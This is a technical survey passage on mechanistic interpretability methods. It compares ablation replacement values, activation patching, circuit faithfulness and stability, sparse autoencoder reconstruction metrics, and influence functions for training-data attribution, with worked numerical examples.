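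The scores attribute the change in a neuron's activation between a reference input and the image, so they depend on the choice of reference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the black reference image with a grey, white or average one, the pattern of strong opposing paths remained but the neuron's net contribution changed. On a few images, nearly all the paths changed sign under the grey or average reference. The neuron's activation on those images lay between its activations on the black reference and the new one, so it rose from one reference to the image and fell from the other.

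The number of paths also grows exponentially with depth. A network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about $10^{28}$ paths. Liu and colleagues wrote a search that found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes, but they cannot guarantee that it will stay fast on other networks. Memory is another obstacle. For GPT-2 small, a single table of slopes between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes. Liu and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer, but grouped its paths by attention head instead of following single neurons.

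Even the strongest paths may be too many to inspect. In the digit network, which has about 1.6 billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, but that could still be more than a million. Close to 10% of the neurons in a layer, or about 13 neurons, accounted for the same share.

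## How scores depend on replacement values, data and estimators

Two researchers can score the same attention head in the same network and get different results without either making a mistake. They may have used different prompts, or one may have run every ablation while the other estimated the results from gradients. They may also have replaced the head's activation with different values. In that case they asked different questions, and using more prompts or a better estimator will not settle the disagreement.

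### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacements

Suppose a component's activation $o$ is 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and a later unit outputs $|o - 5|$, so the output is always 1. The table shows what happens when an analyst replaces the activation.

| Replacement | Value of $o$ | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | +4 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Value from a random prompt | 4 or 6 | 1 | 0 |
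| Constant that does least damage | 4 or 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation shows what the network would do if the component wrote nothing, and mean ablation shows what it would do if the component always wrote its average. The component never takes the value 0 or its average, 5, so both scores describe the network in a state it never reaches. Resampling uses only values that the component does take, but those values may not fit the prompt they are combined with.

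Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the last option in the table. If $M(X)$ is the network's prediction on prompt $X$, and $M(X; a)$ its prediction with the activation fixed at $a$, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a E\big[L\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ measures how far the two predictions differ. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and none of those is below the minimum.

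Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation does harm. It deletes the information about the prompt that the activation passed to later components, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose the output copies an activation that is 1 or −1 equally often. Replacing the activation with its mean of 0 always gives a squared error of 1. Resampling it gives the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so the average squared error is 2. Both procedures delete all of the activation's information about the prompt, so the extra error comes from spoofing. This doubling is also why the formula for the total Sobol index takes half the mean squared change.

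*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports the same effect in Pythia-2.8B, which had to say which of three sports an athlete plays. When the whole model was mean-ablated, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When its activations were resampled instead, it was never right, because the replacements always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

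Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, like the earlier ones about Mary and John. They used gradient descent, starting from the mean, to find the best constant for each attention head and feed-forward block. Their benchmark was patching from the same sentence with different random names, which changes little except the names.

| Replacement | Damage relative to the optimal constant, median component | Rank correlation with patching from other names |
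|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The choice of replacement value changes the ranking of components as well as the size of their scores. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what older methods measure, and that optimal ablation is the natural way to measure importance.

Li and Janson's conclusion depends on counting only information that varies between prompts. Suppose a head signals "the next word is a name" on every prompt in the dataset. The best constant preserves that signal, so the head scores zero even if the network would fail without it. Zero ablation removes the signal and gives the head a high score. Li and Janson would attribute this damage to spoofing, but someone studying how the network comes to produce a name at all would call it the head's contribution.

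### Corrupted prompts

Activation patching involves a similar choice, because experimenters must pick a second run to exchange activations with. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces key words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". The other adds strong random noise to the embeddings of those words. For both, they ran the network on the corrupted prompt, restored some activations from the normal run and measured how far the output moved back toward the right answer.

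Experiments on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL restored the outputs of several neighbouring feed-forward blocks at once. When the prompts were corrupted with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in such layers. When words were swapped instead, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and barely stood out. Part of the peak also came from restoring blocks together. In the noise experiments, the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the blocks' separate effects, so it can't be credited to any single layer.

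Zhang and Nanda found evidence that noise disrupts more of the model than intended. On normal IOI prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 58% of their attention. Swapping one name for the other reverses the names' roles but leaves this pattern intact. With noise, the heads give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steer these heads recovers the full margin between the names in the swapped prompt, but only about half of it in the noisy one. With noise, one head also scored as harmful on two of the three measures tested, although earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping words wherever possible.

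The choice of which output to measure can also hide components. After one swap, the network gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The cut-off for detecting a head was a fall of 0.027. One of the two known harmful heads missed this cut-off, but measuring the margin between the two names detected both.

### Faithfulness scores for circuits

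Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the remaining components still produce the behaviour, the circuit counts as faithful. For IOI, the usual score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{margin with only the circuit intact}}{\text{margin of the full network}} \times 100\%.$$

The researchers who first described a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small reported a score of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats their test with small changes. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, using resampled activations instead of mean activations lowered it, and ablating at every position in the prompt lowered it again. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated individual connections at specified positions, had a median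 score well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network has margins of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios is 538%, because the second ratio divides by a number close to zero. This may be why a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so even when the average is good, the circuit may not behave like the network on many prompts.

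Two ablations can disagree without either being wrong. The same paper examines a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A compiler produced its weights from a short program, without any training. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys them, which makes it seem essential. An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and reported that three search algorithms based on resampling failed to recover it fully. Versions of all three that score connections were perfect when judged against the circuit that resampling defines.

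### Estimating the effect of patching

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between components at the level of detail that circuit studies commonly use. Patching each one exactly takes a separate run for every edge and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure as two ordinary runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass that calculates the slopes. If $F$ is the output, $o$ the normal activation and $\tilde{o}$ its replacement, then

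$$\Delta F \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial o} \cdot (\tilde{o} - o).$$

The estimate assumes that the slope at $o$ holds all the way to $\tilde{o}$. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, applies it to edges.

The estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Let $F = \min(o, 1)$, where the activation $o$ is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the other. Patching lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the EAP estimate is 0. EAP-IG follows Integrated Gradients and averages the slopes at several points between the two prompts. Here the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, which gives $\tfrac13 \times (-3) = -1$. A variant that needs less compute averages only the slopes at the two ends and gives −1.5.

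EAP-IG can also be less accurate than plain EAP. Let $F = o_1 o_2$, where both activations are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the other. Patching $o_1$ alone changes the output by −1, and EAP gives it a score of −1. The usual form of EAP-IG moves the whole input from one prompt to the other. If both activations fall together, the average slope with respect to $o_1$ is 1/2, so its score is −1/2. Adding more points would not change this, because the formula divides the joint change between the two activations instead of estimating the effect of patching one of them.

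### Circuits from resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) compares exact patching scores for the edges of GPT-2 small with EAP's estimates. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was typically about half the mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP estimate was often larger than the mean.

The average score can still be fairly precise when scores vary between prompts. With 100 independent prompts, its standard error is about 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 10% if the two are equal. More prompts cannot correct a systematic error, however. If the output has levelled off on every prompt, EAP will return zero every time. Even small uncertainties can change which edges are selected when an algorithm ranks tens of thousands and keeps a few dozen, because many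 may lie close to the cut-off.

To see how circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped each original dataset, drawing 100 new datasets by sampling its prompts with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each new dataset and measured the overlap of every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The tasks were IOI, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

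| Task | Network | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |

Two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges have an overlap of 0.67. The results for the Llama models on IOI and verb agreement are weak evidence about good circuits, because these circuits' outputs differ from the network's on most prompts. The later-year task is more worrying because its circuits match the network on about four prompts in five, yet a typical pair has little overlap.

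Circuits overlapped more when the experimenters generated new datasets (0.79 on average) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they used bootstrap samples. This is odd, since a fresh sample of the same size should vary at least as much as a bootstrap sample. The error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI also fell from 66% to 15% with new datasets, so the experiments probably differed in more than their sampling method.

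Méloux and colleagues also changed the estimator, the replacement value and how they combined scores across prompts. Some of the resulting circuits had overlaps below 0.1. But on IOI, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges, so one or two edges changed the overlap a lot. For example, a circuit of 3 edges that shares 2 with a circuit of 6 has an overlap of 0.29.

Edge counts are more encouraging. In 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, whereas random circuits of similar size would have included several thousand. The procedures therefore select from a small pool of edges, but differ in which ones they include. Fewer than ten edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

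Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap and the variability of the error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small on verb agreement meets this minimum in the table, and its circuit is a single edge with the default settings. They also want researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes with the replacement. For example, when they corrupted prompts with noise of different strengths, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

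### Comparison with random networks

A stable result can still be an artefact, because a method may give the same result for any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis linked parts of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the pictures because it had not corrected for the number of tests.

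Their remedy extends the randomisation tests for saliency maps to explanations of a network's internals. The analyst chooses a number $T$ that measures how convincing a finding is, such as the faithfulness of a circuit. The analyst then randomises the weights of the network $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis on each random network and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \text{ at least as high as in the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

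A small $p$ means that random networks rarely yield an equally convincing finding.

Probes are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on random versions of it. Probes on every layer of BERT identified the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. Random layers can pass on information about the words in a sentence without having learned anything, so a probe can succeed on them too.

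The study used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under 5%. An analyst who tests all twelve layers of BERT and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests would need at least 239 random networks to reach significance at the 5% level.

Comparing a trained network with a random one can rule out that the architecture, the data and the flexibility of the method are enough to produce the finding. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar". The comparison cannot show that the explanation is correct, because the two networks differ in many ways. For instance, a probe for sentiment may pass the test because the trained network represents sentiment, even if no later layer uses it. The choice of random network also matters. In an experiment on the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained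 embeddings, so that any advantage of the trained network had to come from its layers.

A score can fail the test and still be accurate. For example, the direct contributions in a random transformer add up to its logits just as they do in a trained one. If $T$ is the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of ablation, it might be higher for a random network than for a trained one, since the random network's behaviour could be simpler to predict. The test is therefore much better suited to checking claims about what a network has learned than to checking whether a score is accurate.

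### Which variation is error

A defender of attribution can reply that different questions should have different answers, and that only variation in the answers to one question is error. The compiled transformer supports this reply. Zero ablation and resampling give different results for the connection that carries positions, and the difference correctly shows that the connection's signal is necessary but never varies. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues similarly regard the search for the best explanation as an objective problem once researchers have fixed what they want to explain, which explanations they allow and how they measure error.

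The reply works only if researchers state the question. "The circuit for IOI" (indirect object identification) specifies a set of prompts but not a replacement value, so two people can use the phrase for different things. Even a clear question may not be worth asking. Adding noise to the embeddings gives correct measurements of a disrupted network, but these may be of little use for understanding how the network handles ordinary text.

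The reply also does not cover the bootstrap results, where the circuits changed even though the network, the replacement and the estimator stayed the same. But some variation within a question is also informative. The IOI circuit recovers more of the margin when the repeated name comes first in the opening clause than when it comes second. This difference would remain however many prompts were sampled, and averaging over both kinds of prompt hides it.

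Analysts can separate the sources of disagreement by changing one thing at a time. Comparing EAP with exact patching on the same prompts and replacements measures the estimate's error, and bootstrapping the prompts measures the uncertainty from sampling. If two replacements give scores that differ by more than these two sources can explain, the scores probably measure different things.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that the effect of a specified patch has a single true value, but that even an exact measurement of a large effect doesn't prove the mechanism resides in the patched component, because another part of the network may be able to perform the same function.

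## Variance in activations compared with their use

Many of the components that researchers score are directions that another procedure found in the network's activations. These procedures usually select directions that account for as much of the activations' variance as possible. Such directions may account for little of the variance in the output, because later layers can make no use of a large signal and depend on a small one.

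### Two ways to judge a reconstruction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions gives a compressed copy of each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also makes copies, but it builds each one from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the basic form, for an activation $x$, as

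$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and its copy $\hat{x}$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. TopK autoencoders, for instance, keep only the $k$ largest entries.

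The usual measure of the copy's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{E\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The fraction explained is one minus this.

Another test puts the copy in place of the activation and runs the remaining layers. For a language model, the loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If $L$ is the normal loss, $\hat{L}$ the loss with the copy and $L_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero, then

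$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - \hat{L}}{L_0 - L}.$$

Variance explained and loss recovered can give opposite results. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, $a_1$ with variance 99 and $a_2$ with variance 1, and the output equals $a_2$. A copy that keeps $a_1$ and replaces $a_2$ with its mean explains 99% of the activation variance, but its output is constant. A copy that keeps $a_2$ and replaces $a_1$ with its mean explains 1% of the variance and reproduces the output exactly. If the loss is squared output error and the baseline replaces both coordinates with their means, the first copy recovers 0% of the loss and the second recovers 100%.

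If later layers read the activation through weights $w$, an error $e = x - \hat{x}$ changes the output by $w \cdot e$. FVU depends only on the length of $e$, but the change in output also depends on its direction. An activation's share of the variance can also change without changing any output. For example, multiplying $a_2$ by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 raises $a_2$'s share of the activation variance from 1% to just over half.

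Researchers still treat the fraction of variance explained as a measure of information. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images and concludes that the SAE preserves most of the information in the activations. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the explained variance, because the unexplained 0.22% could include a signal that the classifier needs.

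Loss recovered better reflects how the model uses its activations, but a copy can recover a high percentage and still make the model much worse. If a model's loss is 3 normally, 13 with the activation zeroed and 3.3 with the copy, the copy recovers 97%. The remaining increase of 0.3 could still undo much of the model's training, since the last improvements in loss take the most compute.

### Equal use, unequal variance

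In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether equally useful features take up equal shares of activation variance. They trained a four-layer network to give two answers about each list of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is XOR extended to four variables. The two features were independent, and the trained network got both right on every test case.

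The experiment examined the last layer before the output, where the network only has to read off each answer. To measure how much of the variance in activations a feature explained, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the feature's value and calculated the $R^2$ on new cases. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what such results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

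Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arose because the hard feature can be computed in several ways. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these use different intermediate signals. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance from every pattern of the relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

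Features present in 10% of the training cases also accounted for smaller shares of the variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common features receive more training updates. But some of the difference is arithmetic, because a feature present with frequency $p$ contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$. Even if both features move the activations equally far, this factor is 0.09 for the rare one and 0.25 for the common one.

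The bias towards easy features had exceptions. Among networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of objects, convolutional networks without residual connections favoured colour. ResNets also learned colour first, but they favoured shape. In the small networks, one combination of training method and dropout slightly favoured the hard feature.

The hard feature accounted for only a small share of the variance in activations, but the network still used it. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activations between cases with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Doing so could reverse every answer about either feature without changing the answers about the other, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing those about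 the other feature. Activation variance therefore measures how large a disturbance a signal can withstand, which is different from how much the task depends on that signal.

Variance also distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis checks whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. By this measure, a network trained on both the easy and the hard feature closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature. In one experiment, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

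### One direction with almost all the variance

Large language models can come close to the 99-to-1 example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance. Most of this came from massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text.

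If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the fraction of variance left unexplained outside PC1 was about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

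The model uses PC1, unlike $a_1$ in the example. Massive activations attract attention to particular tokens, and the model depends on this. When Delisle and Tan took a group of 141 features from the Qwen SAE and removed only the part along PC1, the loss rose by 6.1, compared with 0.7 when they removed only the part outside PC1. A copy of the activations needs to have an accurate PC1, but that is not evidence that the rest of the copy is accurate.

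PC1 also interfered with ablation scores for the SAE's own features. Suppose an activation is $(10, 0)$, with PC1 as the first coordinate, and the SAE builds it from two features that contribute $(5, 20)$ and $(5, -20)$. Removing one feature leaves a squared error of $5^2 + 20^2 = 425$, while removing both leaves only $10^2 = 100$. Each feature looks important because it cancels the other's large second coordinate, which is absent from the original activation. The TopK rule limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so it allows infinitely many such pairs.

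Delisle and Tan found signs of this by training each SAE from several random starting points. They counted a feature as shared if another run contained one in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects were not shared, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, as expected from the cancellation in the example.

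The remedy is to subtract PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's reconstruction. The table shows the percentage of features shared between runs.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features, ordinary SAE | Top 50, ordinary SAE | Top 50, PC1 handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
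| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The choice of replacement value matters here too. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's non-zero strengths with other non-zero strengths of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top features were shared even with the ordinary SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, the same test gave only 27.5%.

Features that recur across runs are not necessarily useful for controlling the model. In a test of whether patching five features could switch a model between "is" and "are", handling the first principal component (PC1) separately raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B but only to 2% in Qwen.

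How misleading the reported error is also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. For Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs, the error outside PC1 was typically 99 times the total error. The developers had excluded activations with extreme values during training, but did not state their cut-off. When Delisle and Tan also excluded such activations, which made up 0.8% of the total, the two errors were nearly equal. The two errors were also close in three other published collections.

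### The error that remains

Even with PC1 removed from the calculation, the remaining variance does not measure use, and the error is still substantial. Handling PC1 separately reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

Even small errors in the copies can make a model perform much worse. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with copies from an SAE with 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. In GPT-2 small, copies lowered performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on data from the task being tested, and by 40% when it was trained on general text. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but one large enough to have an entry for every activation would explain nothing.

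Sharkey and colleagues report that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the SAE error's direction and size. The error is therefore not just random noise, and SAEs may be systematically missing some kinds of structure. Some researchers add the error to their circuits as a separate component. The circuit then reproduces the original activations, but that component contains everything the SAE failed to describe.

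*ScopeSAE* (2026) shows that the direction of an SAE's error can determine whether it does harm. The paper splits the error into a part aligned with the model's prediction and a part at right angles to it. Adding the aligned part back to the SAE's copy lowered the loss by 0.111, but adding the other part back raised it by 0.33, so leaving that part out had helped. If the split follows the local slope, the part at right angles should have no effect to first order, so the increase must come from curvature. In that case, the slope at one point is not a reliable guide to which errors matter.

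The model also predicted text better with the copies in *ScopeSAE* than with the original activations, which would give a loss recovered above 100%. A higher score then means better prediction, not a more faithful copy. An alternative is to compare the model's full set of output probabilities before and after inserting the copy. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains one of its baselines, an SAE, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, which is zero only when they are identical. Any change in the probabilities then counts as an error, even one that improves the prediction.

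### Decomposing contributions

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, a method that trains an SAE on how much each hidden unit contributed to a chosen output, rather than on the units' activations. CODEC scores these contributions with Integrated Gradients. In the two-coordinate example, $a_1$ always has a score of zero because the output does not depend on it. All the variance in the scores comes from $a_2$, so an SAE trained on them could not reconstruct them well if it ignored $a_2$.

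The ResNet-50 experiment used the highest logit on each of 50,000 photographs as the output. It added up the scores within each channel (one filter's responses across the whole image) and kept only the positive totals for the SAE. The SAE then found "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. The SAE's reconstructions had an average $R^2$ of 0.85, about the same as the 0.84 for an SAE trained on activations.

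The modes matched the classes of objects better than those found from activations, particularly in the middle layers. To test them, Melander and colleagues removed the most heavily weighted channels in the modes most correlated with a class. Removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to stop the network recognising a class when they chose the channels from contributions instead of activations. Ablation worked less well in a vision transformer, but using contributions still worked better than using activations. For language models, they have tested only how the computation scales.

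These ablations are better evidence of causation than the scores, although Melander and colleagues call the scores a direct causal measure. As usual with Integrated Gradients, the scores depend on the reference and the chosen output, and a unit's score can differ from the effect of changing that unit alone.

The variance of contributions can also mislead. Suppose three units contribute $10z$, $-10z$ and $s$ to a logit, where $z$ and $s$ are independent with variance 1. The first two contributions cancel, so the logit varies only with $s$. Yet a copy that keeps only those two explains 99.5% of the contributions' total variance of 201, while losing all the variation in the logit. Keeping only positive contributions hides the cancellation, and the remaining contributions no longer add up to the logit.

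### Variance as a guide to candidates

Activation variance is the right measure for some purposes. If the goal is to store activations in fewer numbers with the least average squared error, no linear method does better than PCA. When there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a small enough error also guarantees a small effect on the output. But this guarantee depends on the absolute size of the error. In the two-coordinate example, an error of 1% of the activation variance is as large as the whole variance of the output.

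Variance can also suggest which signals to test. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature stood out in the activations and controlled one of the answers. By contrast, the interaction terms in Llama were clearly organised by the gaps between months but had little effect when removed. Testing every candidate will rule out such terms, but it will miss any signal too weak to become a candidate, and Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study whatever is easiest to detect.

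Giving every direction equal weight does not solve the problem, because most directions may be noise. In the network with two answers, the output depends on at most two directions in the last hidden layer. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on Qwen activations rescaled so that their directions had similar variances. The error outside PC1 fell by 39%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its usual value.

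Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the network's behaviour and checking which parts of it the known signals can produce. In one of their networks, keeping the top two principal components preserved every easy answer but left the hard answers at chance, and recovering the hard answers took at least four components. Testing only the easy answers would have suggested that two were enough. The check is much harder for a language model because nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

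## Attributing an output to training examples

A network's components do what they do because of its training data, so an analyst can also ask which training examples an output depends on. Suppose that a language model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", and that one document in its training data states this fact. The document's influence is the "Warsaw" logit of the trained network minus the same logit in a network trained without the document. If $\theta(D)$ stands for the parameters that result from training on dataset $D$, and $m$ for the chosen output, the influence of example $z_k$ is

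$$m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z_k)).$$

Measuring this directly takes one training run for every example, or 50,000 runs for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Most methods therefore estimate it.

### Influence functions

Influence functions replace retraining with a derivative. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that training minimises the average loss $L(\theta) = \frac1N \sum_n \ell_n(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Let $\varepsilon$ run from 0, where example $k$ has its full weight, to 1, where it has none. At the minimum, the slope of the reduced loss is zero:

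$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla \ell_k(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \frac1N \nabla \ell_k$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Following this slope all the way to $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the estimate

$$m(\theta(D \setminus z_k)) - m(\theta(D)) \approx \frac1N\, \nabla m^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k.$$

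The simplest model predicts the same number for every input. If the training values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 4. Here $H = 1$, and the gradient for the value 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the estimated effect of removing that value is $-6/5 = -1.2$. The true effect is $-1.5$, because the other four values have a mean of 2.5. The estimate is off because it is accurate only for small changes, and removing a fifth of the data is a large one. With 1,000 values, the error would be 0.1%.

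The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it and that $H$ has an inverse. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) regard the assumption of a unique minimum as unrealistic for deep learning. For a network with 10 million parameters, $H$ also has $10^{14}$ entries, so methods such as EK-FAC approximate it. Researchers have nevertheless applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters.

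Doubts about these estimates date from 2020, when Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions in deep learning fragile. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) summarises their work as showing that the quality of the estimates depended on the architecture and the training procedure. It also credits Bae and colleagues (2022) with mathematical reasons for not using the derivative to predict the effect of large changes, such as removing whole groups of examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) cites Bae and colleagues as also saying that the usual approximations may not mean the same thing in deep networks as in simpler models.

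Mlodozeniec and colleagues give one account of what influence functions estimate in a deep network. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the training run and tracks how the parameters at each step depend on an example's weight. For gradient descent on the whole dataset with step size $\eta$, this dependence $r$ develops as

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\left(H_t r_t - \frac1N \nabla \ell_k(\theta_t)\right).$$

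If training continues until $r$ stops changing, the bracket must be zero, so $r = \frac1N H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k$, which is the influence function again. Their theorem covers training on random batches and allows many minima, but it requires, among other conditions, that step sizes shrink and that training converges to a local minimum. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. On this account, an influence function estimates how the minimum that training happened to find would shift.

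### Duplicate examples

Suppose two documents state Curie's birthplace and either is enough for the network to learn it. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both changes it. The documents act like the inputs to an OR gate, as redundant components do.

Most methods ignore this kind of interaction. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, states the usual assumption that the effect of removing a set of examples should roughly equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. It adds that Shapley values could in principle solve the problem exactly, though this would require a training run for every subset of the data. But, as with the OR gate, equal Shapley values would not show that removing either document alone changes nothing.

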